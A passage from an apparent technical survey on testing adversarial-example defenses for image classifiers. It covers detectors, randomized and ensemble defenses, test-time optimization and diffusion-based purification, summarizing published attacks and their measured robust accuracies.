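The detector in the last row uses dropout, which switches off random neurons, and flags a picture if the predictions then vary too much. The attack on G failed against this detector because it works on probabilities, whose scale varies too widely, and it still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then sampled many versions of the network with different neurons switched off and looked for a picture that all of them would assign to the target class, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the necessary change was about five times larger than without the detector but still invisible.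 They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

Other detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One detected adversarial digits by their unusual values in the last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. On MNIST these correspond to border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but not in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

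### When two losses get in each other's way

A more common way to attack both models is to minimize L + λg, where L is the classifier's loss for the target label, g is the detector's score and λ is a weight. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that this often stalls because of "perturbation waste", in which the attack can keep lowering the detector's score long after the detector has stopped flagging the picture, while the classifier still gives the right label.

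λ is also hard to choose, because the range of useful values can be narrow and can shift during the attack. For example, in a picture with two pixels, the direction that lowers L fastest might be (1, 0) and the direction that lowers g fastest might be (−0.8, 0.6), with both gradients of length 1. These directions partly oppose each other. With λ = 0.5, the combined step is (0.6, 0.3), which lowers L but raises the detector's score g. With λ = 2, it is (−0.6, 1.2), which lowers g but raises L. Only values between 0.8 and 1.25 lower both. If the detector's gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length, the useful range moves to between 8 and 12.5, so no single λ works for the whole run.

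Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two replacements. Selective PGD uses one gradient at a time: the classifier's until the picture has the target label, then the detector's, switching back if the label is lost. It needs no λ, but each step can undo the previous one. Orthogonal PGD follows the same rule and also removes the part of each step that would affect the other model. While the classifier is not yet fooled, the step follows the negative of

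$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g$$

and once it is fooled, L and g swap places. In the example, the first step becomes (0.36, 0.48). It makes 36% as much progress against the classifier as a full step would, but to a first approximation it leaves the detector's score unchanged.

They used these attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that fooled both models at a 5% false-positive rate, with an l-infinity limit of 0.01.

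| Detector | Original result | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots: planted weaknesses that lead attacks to a recognizable pattern | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis: a network that reads the classifier's activations | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency: disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| SPAM: statistics of differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

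At the more common limit of 0.031, the best attack on each detector succeeded every time. For SPAM, the group replaced the original system's last stage with a small neural network, so that result is better evidence about the pixel statistics than about the original system. Selective PGD did far better than orthogonal PGD on dense layer analysis, so a tester should run both.

### Matching a clean picture

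An attacker can also fool a detector without using its score, by picking a clean picture of the target class and changing the input until the network's internal values match those of the clean picture. Any later calculation based on those values, including the detector's, then gives roughly the same result as for the clean picture.

Tramèr and colleagues used this feature matching against "The Odds Are Odd", a detector that adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the logits shift too much. Standard attacks are easy for it to spot. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the boundary, where a little noise flips the label back. A clean picture has neither peculiarity, so the group minimized the distance to its logits:

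$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here x′ is the attacked picture and x_t is the clean one. The detector's designers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the group also used EOT to average the matching loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had used EOT too, but with PGD's usual loss, which still produced abnormally confident predictions.

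A second target combined a complicated generative classifier with a detector. Minimizing the detector's score directly was slow and didn't work. The defense's CIFAR-10 version first passed the picture through an ordinary pretrained network. Changing the picture so that its features in that network matched those of a clean picture succeeded every time. Feature matching will probably work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because their features are hard to match with small changes to the picture.

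### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is the easy option. He counts a detector as robust on a picture x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label y, and if it flags or correctly labels every picture within ε of x. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

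1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it doesn't flag x̂, return its label.
2. If it does, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't flag, and return the label of that picture.

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any picture x′ that the search finds is close to x as well:

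$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Within that distance, the detector assigns the label y to every picture it accepts, so the classifier returns y. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a similar construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε.

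Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility test. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false positives, the attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary errors. For l2 changes up to 4, one CIFAR-10 detector had 20% false positives, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors, which leaves 56%. If these figures were right, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy for l2 changes up to 2 would exist, but the best one known reached 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, and none of their papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

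Passing this test is weak evidence that a detector works. The detector in "The Odds Are Odd" was one of the two that passed, because its claims implied 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% of the best classifiers. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem also places no limit on computation. Its classifier has to search every picture within ε/2, which is infeasible in practice, so a good detector could exist without leading to a usable classifier. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier as robust as those claims imply. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computation. Results for certified defenses closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier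 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which a defense that does extra computation after it receives the input is provably stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The task is artificial and allows many valid answers to each input, and the proof depends on cryptographic assumptions.

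### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers are more likely to attack their own detectors properly, and their results are more modest. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for sudden jumps in how much a perturbation grows from one layer to the next. On CIFAR-10, their detector has an AUC of 99.99% under AutoAttack, which is not designed to evade it. They also ran PGD on a weighted sum of the classifier's and detector's losses, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and BPDA where needed. At a 5% false-positive rate, this attack failed on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally classified correctly.

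A larger weight might make that test stronger still, since Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest gave the strongest attack at all ten thresholds. They also ran orthogonal PGD, which was designed to replace weighted sums. It left 34%, so it was weaker here than a weighted sum, even though the gradients of the classifier's loss and one of the detector's two scores opposed each other on 99.8% of the examples they measured. Bryniarski and colleagues, who introduced orthogonal PGD, had warned against applying it without checking that it suits the defense. The comparison with older detectors has a related flaw. It reports 62.6% robust accuracy for dense layer analysis at a limit of 0.01, using only orthogonal PGD, although selective PGD had already reduced this to 17%.

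With an adversarially trained classifier, the combined system withstood 93% of the attacks. This figure doesn't count false positives or the classifier's ordinary errors. If the classifier were right on 85% of clean images, robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition would be at least 74%, which would imply a classifier no more robust than those already known at 4/255. The claim is therefore plausible, but that doesn't show it is true, since the claim in "The Odds Are Odd" was also plausible.

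In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second classifier, the verifier, on examples designed to fool both models. They flagged an image if the verifier assigned low probability to the first classifier's answer. They attacked each detector using its own score. With about 5% false positives and a perturbation limit of 8/255, 51% to 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with 97% to 100% for four older kinds of detector. On CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUC was 79%, but it caught only 22% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

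Nearly all of the improvement came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. Without that training, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1%, which means the verifier almost always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. The training used only l-infinity attacks and didn't reliably protect against other kinds of change. Under an l2 attack with a limit of 3, about 95% of successful examples got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house numbers.

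## Testing randomized, ensemble and test-time adaptive defenses

A randomized defense changes the picture or the model randomly on each run. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, and a test-time adaptive defense runs an optimization for each input before it answers. All of these can make gradients harder for an attacker to use. Randomness also complicates scoring, because the same picture can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next.

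### Scoring a defense that changes its answer

Suppose an attacked picture fools a randomized classifier on 10% of independent random draws. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.1 | 10% |
| At least one of ten draws | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% |
| Majority of 11 draws | six or more wrong | 0.03% |

As the number of voters grows, the last figure goes to zero.

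The one-draw rule fits an attacker who gets a single attempt, such as an uploader whom a website bans after the first failure. The any-of-N rule fits an attacker who can easily resubmit the same file and needs only one success, such as a spammer. Scoring by majority vote is fair only if the deployed system uses one. In that case the vote is the classifier, and a tester can still measure how often an attacker succeeds by retrying. With 11 voters, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 0.3% of the time.

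Voting can also help the attacker. If a stronger attack fools 60% of draws, a single draw is right 40% of the time, but a vote over 11 draws is right only 25% of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reports that, in a network with noise added inside it, a vote over 50 draws beat a single draw by about 8 points under weak attacks but did worse under strong ones.

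Accuracy averaged over random draws doesn't show how failures are spread across pictures. A defense with 90% accuracy under attack might fail 10% of the time on each picture, or it might always fail on a tenth of the pictures and never on the rest. After ten independent tries per picture, accuracy drops to 35% in the first case but stays at 90% in the second. Testers should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

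In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the attacker's gain from retrying the "nag factor". They measured it on randomized smoothing, a certified defense that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and simulated an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same picture. A version that reused the same noise always gave the same answer, so retrying gained nothing. The randomized version lost accuracy with each retry and ended up less accurate than the fixed one, even when it voted over 100 noisy copies, as in the original design.

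Defenders also object to how attacks are scored. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must use the defense's average output, and that attackers should average enough draws to estimate it accurately before claiming success. Evaluations at the time typically used 10 to 30 draws. The argument is right if the deployed system also averages enough draws for an accurate estimate. A system that answers after 20 draws should be scored on 20, counting any errors caused by unlucky draws.

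### Too few draws, or badly used ones

Averaging gradients with EOT doesn't guarantee a good attack. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, and its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. They could not share the code or weights, so Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

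The original test had used BPDA with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation, but these imitations were poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate cropping a 224-pixel-wide image. A version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations kept 65% accuracy against the attack with imitation networks, 41% when the attack treated every transformation as the identity, and 26% when it used the exact gradients.

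Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this kind that they could, tuning its differentiable transformations automatically, and attacked that.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The new attack makes three changes to reduce the effect of gradient noise. First, it averages the logits across draws before computing a margin loss, so every draw counts equally. Ordinary EOT instead computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient where the model is confidently right, so if the model labels a cat "dog" on one draw and confidently labels it "cat" on another, nearly all of the gradient comes from the draw where the model is already fooled. Second, the new attack gives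 more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections. Third, it combines several running averages of past gradients. On Imagenette, the running averages alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it to 51%.

AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops at the first misclassification. That is enough against a fixed model, but a randomized model may have misclassified the image by chance. The scoring rule also affects the result. Imagenette accuracy is 77.3% instead of 85.5% if an image counts as broken when any step of AutoAttack fooled the model once.

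Some random defenses can be broken without averaging over many random draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five defenses that others had broken with EOT, using a single draw per step and adjusting only the number and size of the steps. Their attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on all five. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations worked as well as the 30,000 used in the original attack.

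An attack that takes many small steps averages out a defense's noise even with one random draw per step. Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 0.2 and the defense adds normally distributed noise to it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 57.9% of the time, so out of 1,000 small steps, about 579 go the right way and 421 the wrong way, a net gain of 158 steps. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the sign is practically always right and extra draws add nothing. Averaging the gradient over several draws per step (EOT) did help against randomized smoothing with heavy noise. For the same 1,000 gradient computations, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of targeted attacks, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

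### What the randomness contributes

Gao and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt that random transformations can help much. A classifier works well on randomly transformed inputs only if it learns to ignore the transformation, and once it does so perfectly, the defense has no effect. They prove this for a toy problem. Two equally common classes, −1 and +1, produce inputs normally distributed around those values with standard deviation 1, and the classifier returns the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to the input. Retraining shifts the classifier's threshold to compensate for that mean, and a vote over many draws removes the remaining noise, which leaves the original classifier.

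Here are the results of their formulas if the random number also has standard deviation 1 and the attacker may move the input by 0.5:

| Version | Right before the attack | Share of those still right under attack | Right under attack, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a large vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

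Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense seems to help until the classifier adapts to it. The last column shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, and the defense never improves it. The apparent gain in the third column comes from excluding inputs that the classifier already got wrong because of the noise. They saw the same pattern with part of BaRT on Imagenette, where retraining raised ordinary accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%.

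A tester can check what randomness adds to a defense by fixing the random seed and attacking again. Lucas and colleagues did this with three defenses. Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used five or more noisy copies. Robustness also barely changed for a defense that cleans pictures with an energy-based model, which scores how natural a picture looks. But the robustness of a diffusion-based purifier fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. An attacker who knows both patterns could average over them exactly, so at least part of that recovery may reflect a weak attack.

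With the seed fixed, the tester can also run a brute-force check. The tester picks between one and six directions around a picture, tries every point on a grid along them, and compares the result with PGD confined to the same directions. On an undefended model, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable picture that any method found. On k-Winners-Take-All, PGD with one start found 63% of the vulnerable pictures that any method found, and the grid found 95%.

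Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their attacks that randomness rarely helps a defense unless the defense uses it in a principled way. Randomized smoothing does, because its proof depends on fresh noise and no longer holds if an attacker knows the noise in advance.

### Combining weak defenses

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several defenses together might be good enough when no single one is. It tried three combinations on samples of 100 pictures, using only those that the classifier originally got right. The attacks found adversarial examples for every picture against the first two combinations and also defeated the third. The remaining question was how much the combinations increased the change an attacker had to make to a picture.

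**Feature squeezing** compares the classifier's outputs on the original picture, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy, and flags the picture if they differ too much. On MNIST, the attack needed an average l2 change of 1.38 without a defense, 3.86 against color reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination. On CIFAR-10, it needed 0.945 against color reduction alone but only 0.601 against the combination. A picture that fools the combination should nearly always fool color reduction too, so the attack on color reduction alone was probably weaker than it could have been.

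**Specialists plus one** combines a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. The attack summed the losses of all the networks that could vote for the target class. It made them all vote for it with an average change of 2.50, 81% more than a single network required.

Warren He and colleagues tested a combination of three detectors that were not designed to work together. The combination flagged a CIFAR-10 image if any one detector did. The researchers used the highest of the three detection scores in Carlini and Wagner's function for attacking a classifier and detector together. The image change needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

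Adding defenses helped a little, but much less than it would have if an attacker had to solve a separate problem for each one. Examples made to fool only the detector that reads the network's inner layers also fooled the other two detectors 51% and 92% of the time. Examples made for the weakest detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time, so a tester who reuses examples made for one component against the others should start with the strongest component.

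Ensembles can be more robust if their members learn different tasks. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, gave each class a code word and trained the members to predict parts of it instead of all voting on the same label. This ensemble was more robust to adaptive attacks than a regular one, and adversarial training improved it further.

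### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described an ensemble that appeared to match the best adversarially trained models without any adversarial training. The paper reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%.

The defense makes copies of the picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and color, and stacks the copies into one input. It then collects predictions from many layers of the network, because an attack that makes the last layer see a car often leaves earlier layers seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

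1. Subtract each predictor's highest logit from all of its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any predictor now gives it.
3. Score each class by its median over the predictors, or by its k-th highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose three predictors give (cat, dog) logits of (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 20). If we average them, dog wins by 6.7 to 1.7 because one predictor is overconfident. After step 1, the logits are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and step 2 doesn't change them. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins.

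The same rule makes gradients less useful to an attacker. In the example, dog's score depends only on the second predictor, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool the other two. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered it an advantage that the deciding predictor keeps changing as the attacker makes progress. An attacker can avoid the problem by attacking the plain average, so that every predictor contributes to the gradient, and then submitting the resulting inputs to CrossMax. KellerJordan did this with an ensemble of ten models in the public code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, and accuracy fell from about 77% to about 2%.

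The full defense adds randomness to CrossMax. The adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues lowered the defense's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Those are corrected figures, because the first version of the attackers' study, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack code had let some changes reach 160/255, 20 times the limit. Fort also argued that the defense keeps some robustness under a properly limited attack, and that such attacks often change what a person would see in the picture. The first point is fair, but 11% is far below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' much older model keeps under AutoAttack. Attack code needs testing too, and this error is easy to catch by measuring the distance between the final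 picture and the original before counting a success.

### Defenses that optimize at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defenses that run an iterative computation on each input. Most "purify" the image before classifying it, and the others adjust the model's internal values. Each is built on an ordinary fixed classifier, so a tester can check whether the whole system is more robust than the classifier alone.

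The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for the second row, which uses 2/255. The cost is the time taken to classify a picture, relative to the fixed classifier.

| What the defense does to each input | Cost | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles features with a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the values inside each layer | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
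| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Moves the picture toward what a discriminator calls clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Lowers a separate detector's suspicion | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure learned from unlabeled pictures | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
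| Removes noise with an energy-based model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defenses built on a robust classifier improved on it, and four scored lower. Some of these gaps are only one or two points on 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defenses didn't help than that they did harm. The energy-based model in the last row did add some robustness, since its classifier had none on its own, but ordinary adversarial training achieves more without the extra computation.

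The attacks all combined known parts, and no single one worked best against every defense. For the defense in the fifth row, Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and averaged the gradients at all the intermediate pictures, whereas replacing the purification with the identity would have used only the gradient at the final picture. The designers of the defense in the last row had used BPDA on a computation that was already differentiable, the same mistake as in Sabre. The new attack used the true gradient and averaged it over 200 draws at each of ten steps.

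One defense only raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already gives, so it needed hardly any testing. Apart from rounding errors, this can't change the label, and the defense fails on the same pictures as the classifier. Its reported gain of more than 12 points came from flattening the loss surface. Under RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, the score was 66.6% with and without the defense.

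Several of the original papers attacked the fixed classifier and transferred the resulting pictures to the defense. This is a sensible baseline, but AutoAttack's code returns the unmodified picture when the attack fails or the classifier was already wrong, so against a robust classifier most of the transferred pictures were clean. For the defense in the first row, accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred output and 52.2% on the highest-loss pictures from APGD, which were transferred whether or not they fooled the fixed classifier.

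The added computation makes thorough tests slow. If a classifier takes a millisecond per picture, 1,000 attack steps on each of 1,000 pictures take about 17 minutes, ignoring the time for gradients. With 518 times the computation, they take six days. A designer under deadline will be tempted to run fewer steps, which makes the defense look better.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that this extra computation is intentional. BaRT's designers called randomness "one way to construct a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent", and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that slow inference could become a strength if it increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations make attacks harder for someone who can make only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations.

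To show that randomness helps against a white-box attacker, a designer would have to compare the same defense with and without its randomness, using the best attack on each, and plot attack success against the total number of gradient computations. If the two curves meet after a few thousand computations, randomness has only delayed the attack. The evidence for randomness is stronger if the randomized defense's curve levels off lower, or if the computation needed to attack grows much faster than the computation needed to defend. The result should also hold when the attacker can retry.

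Sitawarin and colleagues supply part of such a comparison. Their attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off, whereas ten steps of PGD come close to the best known attack on ordinary models. The extra computation is substantial but still feasible for an attacker. It also burdens the defender, because adversarial training needs a strong attack at every training step. Running 1,000 attack steps each time was infeasible, so the team used 50. On Imagenette, robust accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for Mądry and colleagues' method on a model with no randomness. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below that method's 45.3%.

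## Testing input transformations, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

BaRT's random transformations are one version of an older idea, cleaning a picture before classifying it. The defender can keep an existing classifier, and the cleaning step is meant to erase the attacker's small changes while leaving enough of the picture to recognize. The tester's main difficulty is getting a usable gradient through the cleaning step.

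### From JPEG to generative models

JPEG compression was an early candidate because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. It turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into a set of coefficients, divides each coefficient by a fixed number and rounds the result. If that number is 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, rounds to 4 and decodes to 40. If an attacker shifts the coefficient to 39, it still decodes to 40, so the change has no effect. But if the attacker shifts it to 34, it decodes to 30, and a change of 3 has become a change of 10. Rounding therefore hinders attackers who don't know about it, but an attacker who does can choose changes that it will enlarge.

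Guo and colleagues proposed JPEG compression and other transformations as defenses in one of the ICLR 2018 papers that Athalye and colleagues examined. The others included total variation minimization, which keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the smoothest picture that fits them, and quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean pictures in a database. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero using BPDA, with EOT for the random transformations. Shin and Song bypassed JPEG by making it differentiable. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-50 behind JPEG kept 0.24% accuracy on ImageNet when attacked with perturbations of 8/255.

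Later defenses replaced these fixed rules with learned models of what clean pictures look like. MagNet, from 2017, passes each picture through an autoencoder, a network that encodes and rebuilds it, and rejects pictures that the network rebuilds badly. The system picks from several autoencoders, and its designers hoped that attackers would not know which one it would use. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, computed adversarial examples against them, and found that the examples also fooled MagNet.

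PixelDefend adjusts an image, within a small range, to make it more probable according to a network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones. BPDA broke PixelDefend and partly broke Defense-GAN, which relies on an image generator.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. Nie and colleagues turned one into a defense, DiffPure, in 2022. It first adds noise to the input x:

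$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure's usual setting corresponds to an α of about 0.9. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, it multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change each value by only 0.063, about a fifth of that standard deviation. But random noise mostly cancels out when a classifier adds up many pixels, and in a linear classifier with weights of equal size, the attack would still shift the total about ten times as much as the noise. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the denoising.

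More noise hides the attack better but also destroys more of the image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that ordinary accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose until 200 of the model's 1,000 noise steps and then fell.

In theory, the defense works because adding noise makes clean and attacked pictures statistically more alike, and the diffusion model then produces natural pictures from both. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object in *DiffBreak* that this assumes the denoiser works properly on attacked inputs. The denoiser is a neural network too, and an attack that follows the gradient through the whole defense can steer it towards producing a picture of the wrong class.

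### Three ways to get the gradient

BPDA that replaces the defense with the identity in the backward pass works well against JPEG but poorly against diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG returns an image close to its input, while a diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the identity approximates it poorly. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that DiffPure kept 80% accuracy under BPDA but 44% under PGD with the true gradient.

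The usual way to compute the true gradient is to store the intermediate values of every layer, and DiffPure runs a deep network about a hundred times for each CIFAR-10 image. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory.

DiffPure's evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. The method keeps only the final picture and solves a second equation backwards to recover the earlier pictures and the gradient. The result would be exact with infinitely small steps, but real steps introduce errors. Suppose each step shrinks a value by 10%, so 1 becomes 0.9. A crude reverse step adds 10% of 0.9 and gives 0.99 instead of 1. After a hundred steps each way, the recovered value is 0.37. A good solver is more accurate, but the gradient still depends on how closely it recovers the earlier pictures.

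Lee and Kim instead use a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, such as five. The attacker computes ordinary gradients through this shorter process, then tests the resulting image on the full defense. These gradients are also approximate, but they come from a process that does nearly the same thing as the full one.

Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker stores the picture at the start of each step and discards everything else. To compute the gradient, the attacker goes back through the steps one at a time, reruns each from its stored picture with the same noise, and applies the chain rule:

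$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

If the intermediate values for one step take up a gigabyte, storing them for a hundred steps takes 100 gigabytes. Checkpointing needs about one gigabyte, plus 1.2 megabytes for the hundred stored pictures. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) introduced the technique to attacks on diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues measured constant memory use and about twice the running time.

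Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing they examined. In one case, rounding in a standard software library could make the second pass run the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from the first. A tester can catch such errors by comparing the checkpointed gradient with one computed without checkpointing, on a run short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found differences of at most about one part in a million.

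### DiffPure in successive tests

All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier, WideResNet-28-10. Most of the tests used about 500 pictures.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
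| Lee and Kim | surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | checkpointing | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues | checkpointing | APGD with EOT, scored on one purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | checkpointing | APGD with EOT, scored on the average of 50 | 42.75% |

The fall from 71% to 47%, often credited to better gradients, also reflects a change of attack. Replacing the adjoint method with the surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points under PGD with EOT, but by only about 7 points under AutoAttack. A tester who had fixed the gradient but kept AutoAttack would have reported 64%.

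Switching from the surrogate to exact gradients made little difference. The one-point gap is well within chance for 500 pictures, and scores also vary between runs. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 pictures three times, scoring each picture on a single purification, and measured 48%, 57% and 58%.

The 46.88% that Kang and colleagues reported for DiffAttack is almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure, but this seems to be a coincidence. DiffAttack adds a second loss, which pushes the partly cleaned images away from the noisy ones at the same stage. When Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and purified its images again, accuracy was 55% on one purification and 62% on the average of 50. They warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as one purification fails during the attack can exaggerate its success.

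Averaging over 50 purifications raised ordinary accuracy from 89% to 93% but lowered robust accuracy against the researchers' own attack. A majority vote also lowers robust accuracy under a strong attack.

Weak gradients can also hide a bad design choice. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, guides the denoising so that the cleaned picture stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim compared two measures of similarity with no guidance at all:

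| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

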